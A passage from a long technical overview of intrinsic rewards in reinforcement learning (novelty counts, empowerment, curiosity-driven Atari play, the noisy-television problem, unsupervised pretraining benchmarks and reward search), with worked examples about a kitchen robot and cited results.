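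### Counting visits when nothing repeats

A common novelty reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has visited a state. For the robot that had touched the tap 200 times, the fridge door 40 times and the toaster three times, the rewards are about 0.07, 0.16 and 0.58. The toaster's reward is about eight times the tap's, but it shrinks each time the robot touches the toaster, so the robot spreads its visits around the kitchen.

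This works if the robot can recognise a state it has visited before. Two camera images are almost never identical, so a robot that counted exact images would count nearly every image as new. Researchers have therefore developed substitutes for the count.

The pseudo-count measures how much experience a predictor has with something. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) explains it with a simple predictor of four symbols. The learner checks how much the predictor's probability for a symbol rises after seeing that symbol once more. If it rises from 25% to 40%, the predictor has little experience, and the pseudo-count is 1. If it rises only from 25% to 25.7%, the pseudo-count is 25. A predictor that generalises between similar images can give a pseudo-count even for an image it has never seen.

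Another substitute is distance. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, convert each image into features and reward the learner according to the average distance to the most similar images in a sample of its experience:

reward = log(1 + average distance to the k nearest neighbours)

They also raised each distance to a power equal to the number of features. The reward for an image of the inside of the oven would be high if every other image in the sample showed worktops. They trained the features to have similar values for slightly shifted or recoloured copies of the same image, so that trivial changes would have little effect on the reward.

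Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (RND), use prediction error to measure novelty. They keep one random network fixed and train a second to copy its output. The second network is accurate on images like those it has trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the reward. RND needs no model of what actions do. It was the first method to beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, though it did so with the game's own reward added.

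### Empowerment on a grid

Empowerment doesn't depend on how often the learner has been somewhere. Klyubin and colleagues express it as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is a sequence of one or more actions, S′ is the later sensor reading, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing the actions.

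Suppose a robot stands on a square grid and can move in four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In the middle of a room, the five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Against a wall, one move fails and leaves the robot where it is, just as staying put does, so there are four possible outcomes and its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two moves fail, which leaves three outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

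If the robot in the corner chose equally among the five actions, it would stay put 60% of the time, and its position would carry only 1.37 bits about its choice. It reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits by making the three outcomes equally likely. Empowerment measures what the robot *could* do, so the robot doesn't have to move to keep its score.

A robot that moves to the neighbouring square with the highest empowerment will leave corners and walls. Once it is far enough from them, all the neighbouring squares score the same, so empowerment no longer favours any direction. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv show that an agent on an open grid can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps, which gives an empowerment of 3.70 bits for two steps and 5.93 for five. Looking more steps ahead can make the scores differ again, because it takes in more distant surroundings.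 *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses five steps in a world of four rooms so that the agent can take other rooms into account. But with five actions available at each step, the number of possible sequences grows from 3,125 for five steps to nearly ten million for ten.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the agent could push the box, its five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could choose where the box ended up as well as where it ended up itself. If the box was fixed, empowerment near it fell slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some routes. If the agent's sensor didn't register the box, a pushable box made no difference to empowerment. A kitchen robot that sought empowerment would therefore be drawn to drawers and trolleys, provided its sensors registered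 their positions.

### Playing games without seeing the score

In 2018, Burda and colleagues published the first large-scale study of agents trained on curiosity alone. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The agents' only reward was prediction error. The researchers recorded the game scores but didn't use them in training.

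Most of the scores rose anyway. The agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained to maximize the score. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels. A simulated four-legged robot began to move as if walking. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, the rallies grew long enough to break the game's emulator.

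*Breakout* shows why the scores rose. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each brick knocked out earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the game restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times and no longer finds surprising. A curious agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play, as the designer wanted.

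Burda and colleagues took care to ensure that curiosity caused this. Most training programs tell an agent when a game has ended, and future rewards stop there. That signal can reveal the goal, since an agent that earned one point for every moment alive would do well at *Breakout*. They removed the signal, so death became just a move to a familiar scene.

They suggest that curiosity fits many games because designers arrange them to lead players from one new thing to the next. The agent could do worse than random play where exploring had little to do with scoring, or where it explored poorly, as in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. Nobody arranges a kitchen to reward curiosity in this way. A robot that drops a plate there gets an unpredictable arrangement of fragments instead of returning to a familiar scene, so the same reward could teach it to break things.

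### Results since 2018

Better features have taken curious agents further. BYOL-Explore, which Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, describe, learns its features by predicting its own features of later images, and uses the error in those predictions as the reward. Without any reward from the game, it explored more than 20 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* on average, against 17 for the best published result with RND. Guo and colleagues also tested it on ten Atari games chosen because exploring them is hard. The scores for six of them are:

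| Game | Average human | Curiosity alone | Curiosity and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q\*bert* | 13,455 | 200,081 | 358,270 |
| *Alien* | 7,128 | 10,965 | 124,524 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 5,147 | 13,518 |
| *Hero* | 30,826 | 22,079 | 153,124 |
| *Pitfall* | 6,464 | 1,499 | 25,176 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 101 | 1,980 |

With curiosity alone, the agent beat the average human in three of the ten games. When it also received the game's score as a reward, it beat the average human in eight and did better than with curiosity alone in all ten. These are the highest scores at any point in training, so they make both versions look better. Guo and colleagues also stopped the curiosity reward when a game ended. They consider this harder because it discourages risks. But it also gives the agent a reason to stay alive, which Burda and colleagues had deliberately removed.

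*Nuclear Norm Maximization Based Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2022) reports another agent without task reward that exceeded human scores in nine Atari games. Curiosity alone has worked less well in more complicated environments. In a set of eight 3D tasks that require an agent to handle objects in the right order, BYOL-Explore earned any reward in only two when trained on curiosity alone. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) finds that agents driven by curiosity alone can't complete Game Boy games, and uses curiosity only to search for interesting stretches of play. Its agents train in successive generations, and each generation earns reward only for scenes that earlier ones didn't find.

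*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with artificial agents in *Crafter*, a game like *Minecraft* in which players gather materials and build tools. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without instructions or a visible score. The agents trained for a million steps, some rewarded for novelty, some for varied states and some for the game's achievements. Adults did better than both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent (those rewarded for novelty or varied states) on every measure of exploration. The agents rewarded for achievements also did better than the intrinsically motivated ones on most measures, partly because several of the measures count achievements.

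Lidayan and colleagues then calculated how varied each player's states were, how much influence the player had experienced (a form of empowerment) and how much information the player had gained. People who explored more successfully scored higher on variety and empowerment, but not consistently on information gain. This doesn't establish that they were seeking variety or empowerment, because the researchers counted a player's inventory as part of the state, so anyone who built more tools would tend to reach more kinds of state. The timing is more informative, because variety rose quickly and then levelled off while empowerment rose steadily. This again favours novelty at first and control later. Belikov similarly suggests that some drives fail in different ways and could compensate for one another's weaknesses.

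### The noisy television

Curious agents are known to be drawn to randomness. Suppose a television switches to one of 16 equally likely channels whenever a robot presses a button. If the reward for an observation is its surprise, −log₂ of the probability that the robot's model gave it, the robot gets log₂ 16, or 4 bits, for every press even when its model is perfect. The television's reward therefore never falls towards zero as the robot learns, unlike the toaster's.

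Burda and colleagues didn't see this happen in their games, so they built a test. An agent in a nine-room maze was rewarded only for reaching the last room. It never got there without curiosity, but typically learned to get there every time once curiosity was added. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the last room consistently.

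Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a hidden part of the environment can have the same effect as a truly random television. If the family fills an opaque biscuit tin with something different every morning, the robot may never be able to predict what is inside, even though the family knows.

Researchers describe the problem as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much experience the learner gets. A good curiosity reward should respond only to epistemic uncertainty, but a learner that meets something unpredictable can't easily tell which kind it is facing.

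Hou and colleagues compared several remedies in a simulated valley where a car has to build up speed to climb out. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In a second version, an extra control froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The agents could also find three small, randomly placed rewards, so this wasn't a test of curiosity alone.

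| Reward | What it relies on | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | The agent's actions don't cause the noise | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | Noisy images become familiar | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | The agent can estimate the noise early enough | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement | With enough data, all the models predict the same average | 91.2% | 61.0% |
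| Learning progress | Errors fall noticeably where there is something to learn | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Inverse-dynamics features can filter out a television that is already on, because the agent's actions don't affect it. They help little once the agent holds the remote control, because the noise then reliably indicates which button the agent pressed.

RND doesn't have to predict what comes next, but random images may stay unfamiliar for a very long time. In another test, from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trying to reach a goal. Adding the television reduced the RND agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with about 8% for the other agent.

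Estimating the noise and subtracting it takes data. In a simpler test with images of handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues found that this reward took about 400 steps to disappear for both predictable and random changes, and was higher for the random ones for part of that time. Their own learning-progress reward disappeared in about 150 steps and was similar for both kinds of change throughout.

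Learning progress lost the least when noise was added to the valley, but without noise it explored less than disagreement. With noise, it led disagreement by six percentage points, which was less than the variation between its own runs. The test is therefore stronger evidence that both methods can withstand noise than that either one is best.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the move to learning progress as a shift towards "what the agent is coming to understand". Learning progress is hard to measure because a model's error on a single event can go up by chance even while the model improves. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the previous model's average error and compare the new error with that. They proved that an idealised form of this reward is zero exactly when the learner has gained no information, but the proof assumes that the noise has a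 constant size and a bell-shaped distribution. A progress reward may also lead a robot to give up if it needs a hundred attempts before it gets any better at predicting where a tossed pancake will land, just as it would give up on predicting random noise on a television.

### A toy with nothing left to teach

A learner can stay drawn to something random even when it knows exactly how random that thing is. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. Play mode leaves the display on but doesn't tell the agent whether the alarm will ring. When the agent presses buttons, the display shows digits and random colours according to a rule the agent already knows.

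Inspection is the more informative choice, since the agent can hear the alarm in either mode and could simulate the display for itself. Yet Viteri and colleagues proved that the best policies for several standard rewards choose play. Play earns more novelty reward over a long enough period because the display produces a greater variety of observations. It earns more surprise reward because the colours remain unpredictable. It earns more empowerment reward because the agent can choose which digit appears, and that control is worth one bit each time. Noise that the agent can't influence doesn't increase empowerment, but access to a toy does, even after the agent has completely mastered it. These results concern policies that maximise each reward perfectly, so poor training can't explain them.

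An agent rewarded for information gain, the change in its beliefs about how the world works, chooses to inspect as long as it values earlier rewards more than later ones. If it values them equally over an unlimited time, the two modes tie, because the agent starts with two bits of uncertainty about the alarm and, on average, will eventually resolve them by waiting in either mode.

Viteri and colleagues also proved that this kind of tie can't occur when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability. A policy that is strictly better at exploring then always has higher total information gain. But the agent must start with a set of possible worlds and update its beliefs about all of them. Hou and colleagues note that even approximating this calculation takes a lot of computation when the observations are images, so they use learning progress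 as a substitute that takes less.

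## Training without a task, then testing on one

A curious robot may learn a great deal and still be no help to people. To test whether its learning is useful, researchers divide training into two phases. In pretraining, the learner acts in its environment with only an intrinsic reward. The researchers then reveal a task, and the learner adapts to it over a limited number of further steps, using the task's reward.

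Researchers usually compare the pretrained learner's score with two others. One comes from a learner that starts from scratch in the second phase and gets the same number of steps on the task. Beating it shows that pretraining taught something useful, but this is a weak test because the pretrained learner has had millions of extra steps. The other score comes from a learner that had the task from the start. That comparison bears more directly on whether a learner needs its eventual goal, because it measures how much the pretrained learner lost by not having that goal during pretraining.

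### The 2021 benchmark

For years, researchers tested the drives they designed for their agents on different tasks and with different learning algorithms, so nobody could tell which drive worked best. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to make comparison possible. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm has to reach one of four targets.

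Laskin and colleagues compared eight intrinsic rewards and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. Each learner had up to two million steps of pretraining and then 100,000 steps on each task. The researchers would have called the benchmark solved if a pretrained learner had matched one trained on the task itself for two million steps.

The best methods reached only 40–70% of that reference. When learners received exact body readings, such as joint positions, training from scratch often worked about as well as pretraining. Most methods lost a further 20–50% when they had to learn from camera images.

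The choice of drive mattered a lot on some tasks. Using body readings as input, the four-legged robot scored 229 for walking when it had no pretraining. It scored 826 after pretraining with RND, 721 with disagreement, and only 143 with prediction error in inverse-dynamics features. Overall, curiosity rewards and rewards for varied states did about equally well, while methods that look for distinguishable skills did worse.

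Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill methods used too few labels. The easiest way for a robot to make a handful of skills distinguishable is to lie on the ground in different positions. This weakness did not show in earlier experiments because their simulations stopped when the robot fell over. The robot therefore had a hint to stay upright even without a reward, much as the end of a game can reveal the goal in *Breakout*. The benchmark's trials have a fixed length, so the robot gets no such hint.

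More pretraining didn't reliably help, either. In half of the 18 comparisons that Laskin and colleagues plotted, further pretraining either didn't improve performance or made it worse. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*. Rewards for novelty or surprise change as the learner gains experience, so a robot may explore the whole kitchen and still end up with a policy that keeps it in one corner.

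Their alternative is to train a single policy to spread its time over as many states as it can. In the simplest case, training squares the share of time spent in each state and minimises the sum. A robot that spends 80% of its time at the sink and 10% each at the hob and the charger scores 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, while one that divides its time equally among the three scores about 0.33. In navigation tasks with rare rewards, policies trained this way adapted better than those from standard methods.

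### What a world model can carry over

The benchmark's poor results from images were due more to what the learners kept from pretraining than to their drives. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, repeated the test with learners that build a world model and practise inside it.

| Learner | Average score, as a share of the task-trained reference |
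|---|---|
| No pretraining, no world model | 18% |
| No pretraining, with a world model | 28% |
| Pretraining with disagreement, no world model | 39% |
| Pretraining with disagreement, with a world model | 77% |
| The full method | 94% |

They attribute this to the fact that everything the original learners carried over depended on the intrinsic reward. A policy trained to seek surprises may not help much with walking, and an estimate of how much surprise lies ahead doesn't predict how much reward the task will give. A world model's predictions, however, remain valid when the reward changes.

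The full method keeps the world model and discards the old estimates of future reward. It keeps the exploring policy for the walker and the four-legged robot, which earn some reward at almost every step, but not for the arm, which earns reward only near its target. It also uses a different curiosity reward and plans several steps ahead before each action. With this method, longer pretraining did help, at least up to about four million steps.

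The results behind the 94% average were uneven. The pretrained walker scored 938 for flipping, against 778 for the reference, but the pretrained four-legged robot scored only 642 for running, against 904. Still, the pretrained learners had 100,000 steps on each task, while the reference had two million. For any one body, pretraining once and adapting to all four tasks takes 2.4 million steps, while training four reference learners takes 8 million.

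### Twenty-four drives in one framework

Keller and colleagues later compared a much broader set of 24 intrinsic rewards. They classify nine as forms of curiosity. Another four reward the learner for reaching states it has seldom visited. The other eleven reward it for reliable control over outcomes, and include several versions of empowerment and of skill variety.

All the learners use DreamerV3, a widely used method that learns a world model and trains policies on imagined sequences of events. The intrinsic reward affects the model only by changing where the learner goes, so a better model is evidence that the reward led to better experience. Keller and colleagues also tried three ways of training the model. One reconstructs what the learner observed, another predicts the features of the next observation, and the third matches the model's internal state to the features of the current observation.

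The first tests were zero-shot, meaning that the learner could train a policy for a task inside its world model but could not practise the task in the real environment. They included all 25 tasks in a standard set of simulated bodies, and the learner received body readings instead of images. After a million steps of pretraining, many of the drives produced learners that matched the reference learner, which had trained on the tasks themselves. The summary score averages only the middle half of the results, so a learner could match the reference and still fail a few tasks.

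The results were much worse in Craftax, a version of the game *Crafter*. After five million steps of pretraining, the best learner reached 51% of the task-trained reference's performance. Its drive was plain prediction error, the simplest form of curiosity in the study. Many of the drives to seek rarely visited states or control gave no advantage over random actions.

Learning from images can't be the whole explanation, because curious walkers also did well from images. Keller and colleagues point instead to the structure of the game. A simulated body obeys the same mechanics whether it is flailing or walking, so a model learned from one kind of movement helps with the other. In Craftax, by contrast, many achievements depend on earlier ones. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the player must find the right resources and combine them over a long sequence of actions. The model has to retain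 information from much earlier, and the learner has to plan much further ahead. Keller and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of estimating mutual information from images also hurt the control drives.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the world model was at fault. They varied how long a learner trained inside its model before it practised in the real environment. For the walker, more training inside the model always helped. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the zero-shot score but made later adaptation worse, and 500,000 updates made adaptation worse still without improving the zero-shot score. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor on the steps needed for further progress, so a policy trained in it for too long would become fixed in the behaviour it had already learned.

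Their best results in Craftax after adaptation came from Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of a state's novelty. The short-term measure compares the state with others in the same short stretch of experience, and the long-term measure compares it with everything the learner has seen. Keller and colleagues think the short-term measure supplies some of the memory the world model lacks, but the evidence is modest. Adding this measure to RND raised the average gain across nine settings from 20.1% to 23.8%, and no experiment tested whether giving the world model a better memory would fix the problem.

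They also tested the drives on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. After a million steps, a learner driven by RND could open the microwave every time. None of the 24 drives led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. With any of these drives, the robot would have needed further training before it could cook.

### Rewards that the learner recorded but didn't follow

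A learner can't train for a task in its imagination unless it can tell which imagined outcomes would earn reward. For the zero-shot tests, Keller and colleagues recorded the task rewards that the learner happened to earn during pretraining and trained a separate network to predict them. They blocked this network from influencing either the world model or the exploring policy. The task therefore didn't guide exploration, but the learner had examples of what the task rewarded before the test began.

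This may not matter if the robot's owners can go through its recordings after the month is over and score each scene for cleanliness, since the scores would supply the same information. The theorems about exploring first and planning later make a similar assumption, that the learner receives the whole reward function when planning begins. Pratticò and colleagues object that in many applications nobody can score old experience, and the learner sees a reward only when it reaches the goal.

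To measure this advantage, Rajeswar and colleagues let some learners train a reward predictor during pretraining, again without affecting exploration, and compared them with learners that saw no task reward until adaptation. The early information made little difference for the walker and the four-legged robot, but it helped the arm, whose rewards are rare. Rewards in Craftax are also tied to particular achievements, so the 51% might well be lower if task rewards were withheld until adaptation.

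The same research gives reason for caution about zero-shot results in general. Learners that used their pretrained model and reward predictor only for planning did better than learners with 100,000 steps of practice but no pretraining. They did much better still after 100,000 steps of practice of their own, which filled gaps in their knowledge of both the environment and the task. In *InDRiVE* (2025), a study of simulated driving, the software follows the stricter rule of neither computing nor storing any task reward during pretraining.

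### When pretraining repays its cost

Keller and colleagues tested adaptation by keeping the world model and the recorded experience but replacing the policy, the reward predictor and the estimates of future reward with untrained ones. After 500,000 steps on the Craftax task, the learner pretrained with Never Give Up scored 15.8. A learner that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and needed about 3.11 million to reach 15.8. Pretraining therefore reduced the practice needed to reach that score by a factor of about six.

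That comparison leaves out the five million steps of pretraining. With those included, the pretrained learner took 5.5 million steps to reach a level that the other learner reached in 3.11 million. For a single task, pretraining without the goal therefore took about 1.8 times as many steps as having the goal from the start.

Pretraining may still be worthwhile if the learner will face several tasks, because it happens only once. Each task then costs 0.5 million steps instead of 3.11 million, a saving of 2.61 million. The number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

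5 million ÷ 2.61 million ≈ 1.9

so pretraining would pay for itself on the second task.

| Tasks | Learning each from scratch | Pretraining once, then adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.11 million steps | 5.5 million steps |
| 2 | 6.22 million | 6 million |
| 5 | 15.55 million | 7.5 million |
| 10 | 31.1 million | 10 million |

This is only an illustration, since Keller and colleagues tested adaptation to just one task in Craftax. It assumes that pretraining would save the same number of steps on every later task. A simpler task might take far fewer than three million steps to learn from scratch, leaving fewer to save. If the average saving were half as large, it would take four tasks to make up for the steps used in pretraining.

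The figures probably also overstate the benefit of pretraining. Never Give Up with a reconstructing world model was the best of 72 combinations, and a designer who had to choose in advance might have picked a worse one. Keller and colleagues also scored the two learners in slightly different ways, and they describe their efficiency figures as estimates. The first updates to the untrained reward predictor seem to have used task rewards recorded during pretraining, which a robot with no information about its job wouldn't have.

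Even so, the break-even point is very different from that in the worst-case theorems, where a family with a toy kitchen of 100 states would need 100 jobs to justify exploring without a goal. Those theorems cover even rewards chosen by an adversary. The Craftax learner had to do reasonably well at one task, in a game that its designers had filled with things worth finding.

### Pretraining on empowerment

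Researchers have mostly tested empowerment as a way to encourage exploration or to control an agent that never receives a task. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) asked whether a policy that seeks empowerment is a good starting point for learning tasks. They used a small grid world where the agent can move in four directions or wait, and every task is to reach a particular square.

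They first had to decide how many steps ahead the agent should look. With one step, most squares have the same empowerment. With 32, the agent can get almost anywhere from almost anywhere, so the values are again nearly uniform. Schneider and colleagues therefore added up the values for every horizon and gave longer ones less weight:

discounted empowerment = E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …

Eₙ is the empowerment over n steps and λ is 0.95, so one-step empowerment counts about five times as much as 32-step empowerment.

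Agents that had learned to seek squares with high discounted empowerment then practised reaching goals. With REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, they learned faster than agents that started from scratch. The advantage was smaller with an algorithm that also estimates future reward, and there was no clear advantage with PPO, a more sophisticated and popular algorithm. With deep Q-learning, pretrained agents learned faster and reached better final scores. Schneider and colleagues think that empowerment mainly makes learning less erratic, which would explain why it adds little to an algorithm that is already stable.

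They also tested a different use of empowerment, in which the agent chose its actions in the proportions that make their outcomes most informative. This helped too, but less than moving to squares with high empowerment. It is close to the average behaviour that Eysenbach and colleagues proved to be the safest starting point when an adversary chooses the task. The two results are compatible, because the starting point that best protects against the worst task may not be the best on average, and the proof concerned learned skills rather than single actions.

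The experiment is weak evidence that a robot could prepare itself in this way. Schneider and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every square from the known rules of the grid, so the agent didn't have to discover what its actions could do. Pretraining also took about as many steps as the later practice, and the learning curves leave those steps out. The squares with the highest empowerment also tend to lie in the open, away from walls. An agent that had learned to go to the middle of a room might have gained a similar advantage, since the middle is closer to most goals, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. Keller and colleagues' results for empowerment are no more decisive, because they relied on simplified estimates, mostly over a single step.

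### Who chooses the tests

A learner can do well in these experiments either because its drive builds broad competence or because the researchers happened to choose tasks that suit the drive. The benchmark's arm shows how much the choice of task can matter. Policies trained to explore tended to move the arm far from its starting position, but the targets were usually nearer. An untrained policy stayed close to the start and found them more easily, and its advantage grew as Rajeswar and colleagues made the targets smaller. Random actions were also among the better ways to collect experience for the arm's world model. If the targets had been at the limit of the arm's reach, the exploring policies might have done better than the untrained one.

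Researchers also choose the training and test environments, including how much they differ. Rajeswar and colleagues consider a main limitation of the benchmark to be that the environment hardly changes between pretraining and testing, which favours learners with a world model. They pretrained some learners on the normal bodies and then tested them with delays, noisy actions and legs of different lengths. With mild or moderate changes, the pretrained four-legged robot still did better after 100,000 steps than a learner trained from scratch for a million. *InDRiVE* tests its driving policies in a town they haven't seen, and *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), whose learners set their own goals, allows the training and test environments to come from different distributions.

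Even if a learner never sees a task reward while it explores, its designers can also use the test tasks to decide how it explores. Laskin and colleagues tried several settings for each drive and kept those that performed best. Rajeswar and colleagues decided whether to keep the exploring policy based on how often each task gives reward. Anyone who now picks Never Give Up for a game like Craftax is relying on test scores in Craftax.

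Schneider and colleagues avoided one of these problems by testing their simpler agents on every possible goal square, with 835 runs for each algorithm, so they couldn't favour convenient goals. This is practical in a small grid where every task has the same form. For a kitchen, the nearest equivalent would be to fix the drive and all its settings, finish pretraining, and only then ask someone who wasn't involved in the design to choose the tasks.

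## Whether a curiosity drive carries a hidden goal

If an outsider chose the test tasks, designers couldn't fit a drive to one particular test. But the outsider would probably choose jobs like making toast or wiping the table, and designers favour curiosity and novelty partly because those drives have helped with similar jobs before. A critic can object that the drive's formula can leave out the eventual goal only because goals of that kind were already used to choose it. Evolution may have selected animals' drives in the same way. On this view, a curious robot succeeds because its designers guessed well about the tasks it would face, so its success doesn't show that it could learn without their guess.

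### Searching for a reward

Researchers can reproduce this kind of selection on a computer. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, the score by which the researchers judge its whole life. They look for

best reward function = the r that maximises E[ fitness of a lifetime spent learning from r ]

where the average covers all the environments in which the agent might find itself.

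Their first world is a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between lifetimes. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and satisfies its hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a one in ten chance at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

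| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the important difference is the 0.04 penalty for also being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalized thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate less.

One version of the search described earlier, in which food was hidden in boxes, provided no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function still encouraged the agent to open boxes during that time, so it was ready to eat when the food arrived. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point. This resembles the kitchen robot's month without a task, except that the researchers had scored every reward function by how much the agent eventually ate.

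A later experiment by Singh and colleagues produced a reward that looks much more like curiosity. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could see only when they were on the same square. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers tested combinations of two rewards, one for eating and one equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The best combination gave the second reward almost seven times the weight of the first.

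| What the bird was rewarded for | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating planned carefully, but with a poor world model. It assumed it could predict what would happen next from what it currently observed, so it expected worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The reward for neglected actions made it search the corridors.

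Such a reward makes up for a limitation of the agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make this a general design principle in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, and *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* suggests that searching for rewards should help most when environments vary or change, or when lifetimes are short. Singh and colleagues also cite an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best to care directly about its number of descendants, while an agent without that understanding can benefit from caring about intermediate things.

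These experiments support the critic's account of where drives come from. However, the reward for neglected actions isn't specific to worms or corridors, and it could work just as well for a bird looking for nesting material.

### A searched drive on a new task

If a reward found by search only encoded the goals used to select it, it should help little with other goals. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this in small simulated rooms. The agent had a "need" for each of four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and operating a door or box. It earned reward when an event reduced a need. Metoyer searched for the need strengths that most helped agents learn two tasks, then tried the best reward on a third. All the agents also received the task's own reward, so the experiment measures whether a drive helps with a known goal.

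The figures are average success rates over the whole of training:

| Task | No drive | Novelty | Searched needs | Hand-designed needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (used in the search) | 29% | 60% | 84% | 90% |
| UnlockPickup (used in the search) | 0.3% | 0.6% | 35% | 7% |
| KeyCorridor (new) | 0.4% | 6% | 46% | 77% |

The reward found by search clearly helped with the new task. But all three tasks involve fetching a key and unlocking a door. The winning reward gave credit for the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each attempt, so it had captured something the tasks had in common.

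Metoyer suspects the hand-designed needs did better on the new task because they contained more of the goal. In that task, the only pickup that counted was the key, and the only door that counted was the one that started locked. In UnlockPickup, where any pickup or door counted, the hand-designed needs did much worse than the searched ones. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of which events counted. But it shows how a designer could reveal much of a task by choosing what a drive responds to.

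Metoyer then added a button that satisfied all the agent's needs at once. Agents trained with the searched reward collected almost all the intrinsic reward available, but their average success on DoorKey fell from 83% to 14%, lower than that of agents with no drive. The search had never included such a button, so it couldn't reject rewards that made the button attractive.

### No drive was best throughout

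How well a drive suits its environment matters even when no task is involved. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six drives in simulated mazes of 100 states. The drives were novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, a reward for varied actions and outcomes, and a reward for reaching places that are hard to reach from elsewhere. The agents started without a map and explored for 2,000 steps. Gruaz and colleagues measured how many states the agents discovered, how accurate their world models were, and how evenly they spread their visits.

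| Kind of maze | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rooms and corridors | Novelty, surprise and information gain discovered states about equally fast |
| Many one-way routes into one room | Novelty discovered states fastest |
| Many one-way routes out of one room | Surprise and information gain produced better models than novelty |
| One room with partly random movement | Surprise kept agents in that room, so their visits were uneven |
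| One room of each kind | Surprise and information gain again did well at building models |

Changing only the layout could reverse the ranking. Novelty was among the best drives when most of the states formed a line with many routes back to a trap, but among the worst for discovering states and building a model when the same number of states formed a branching tree. An agent seeking novelty could follow one branch to somewhere new and leave the others unexplored, while an agent seeking information favored actions it hadn't tried.

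Agents driven by empowerment did badly in every kind of maze. They had to estimate empowerment from their own incomplete models, in which unexplored places seemed to offer no control, so they stayed where they were. When Gruaz and colleagues gave them a correct model, they went to the room with the most exits. Their failure with incomplete models is consistent with how people stopped favouring empowering combinations when the game's elements had nonsense names.

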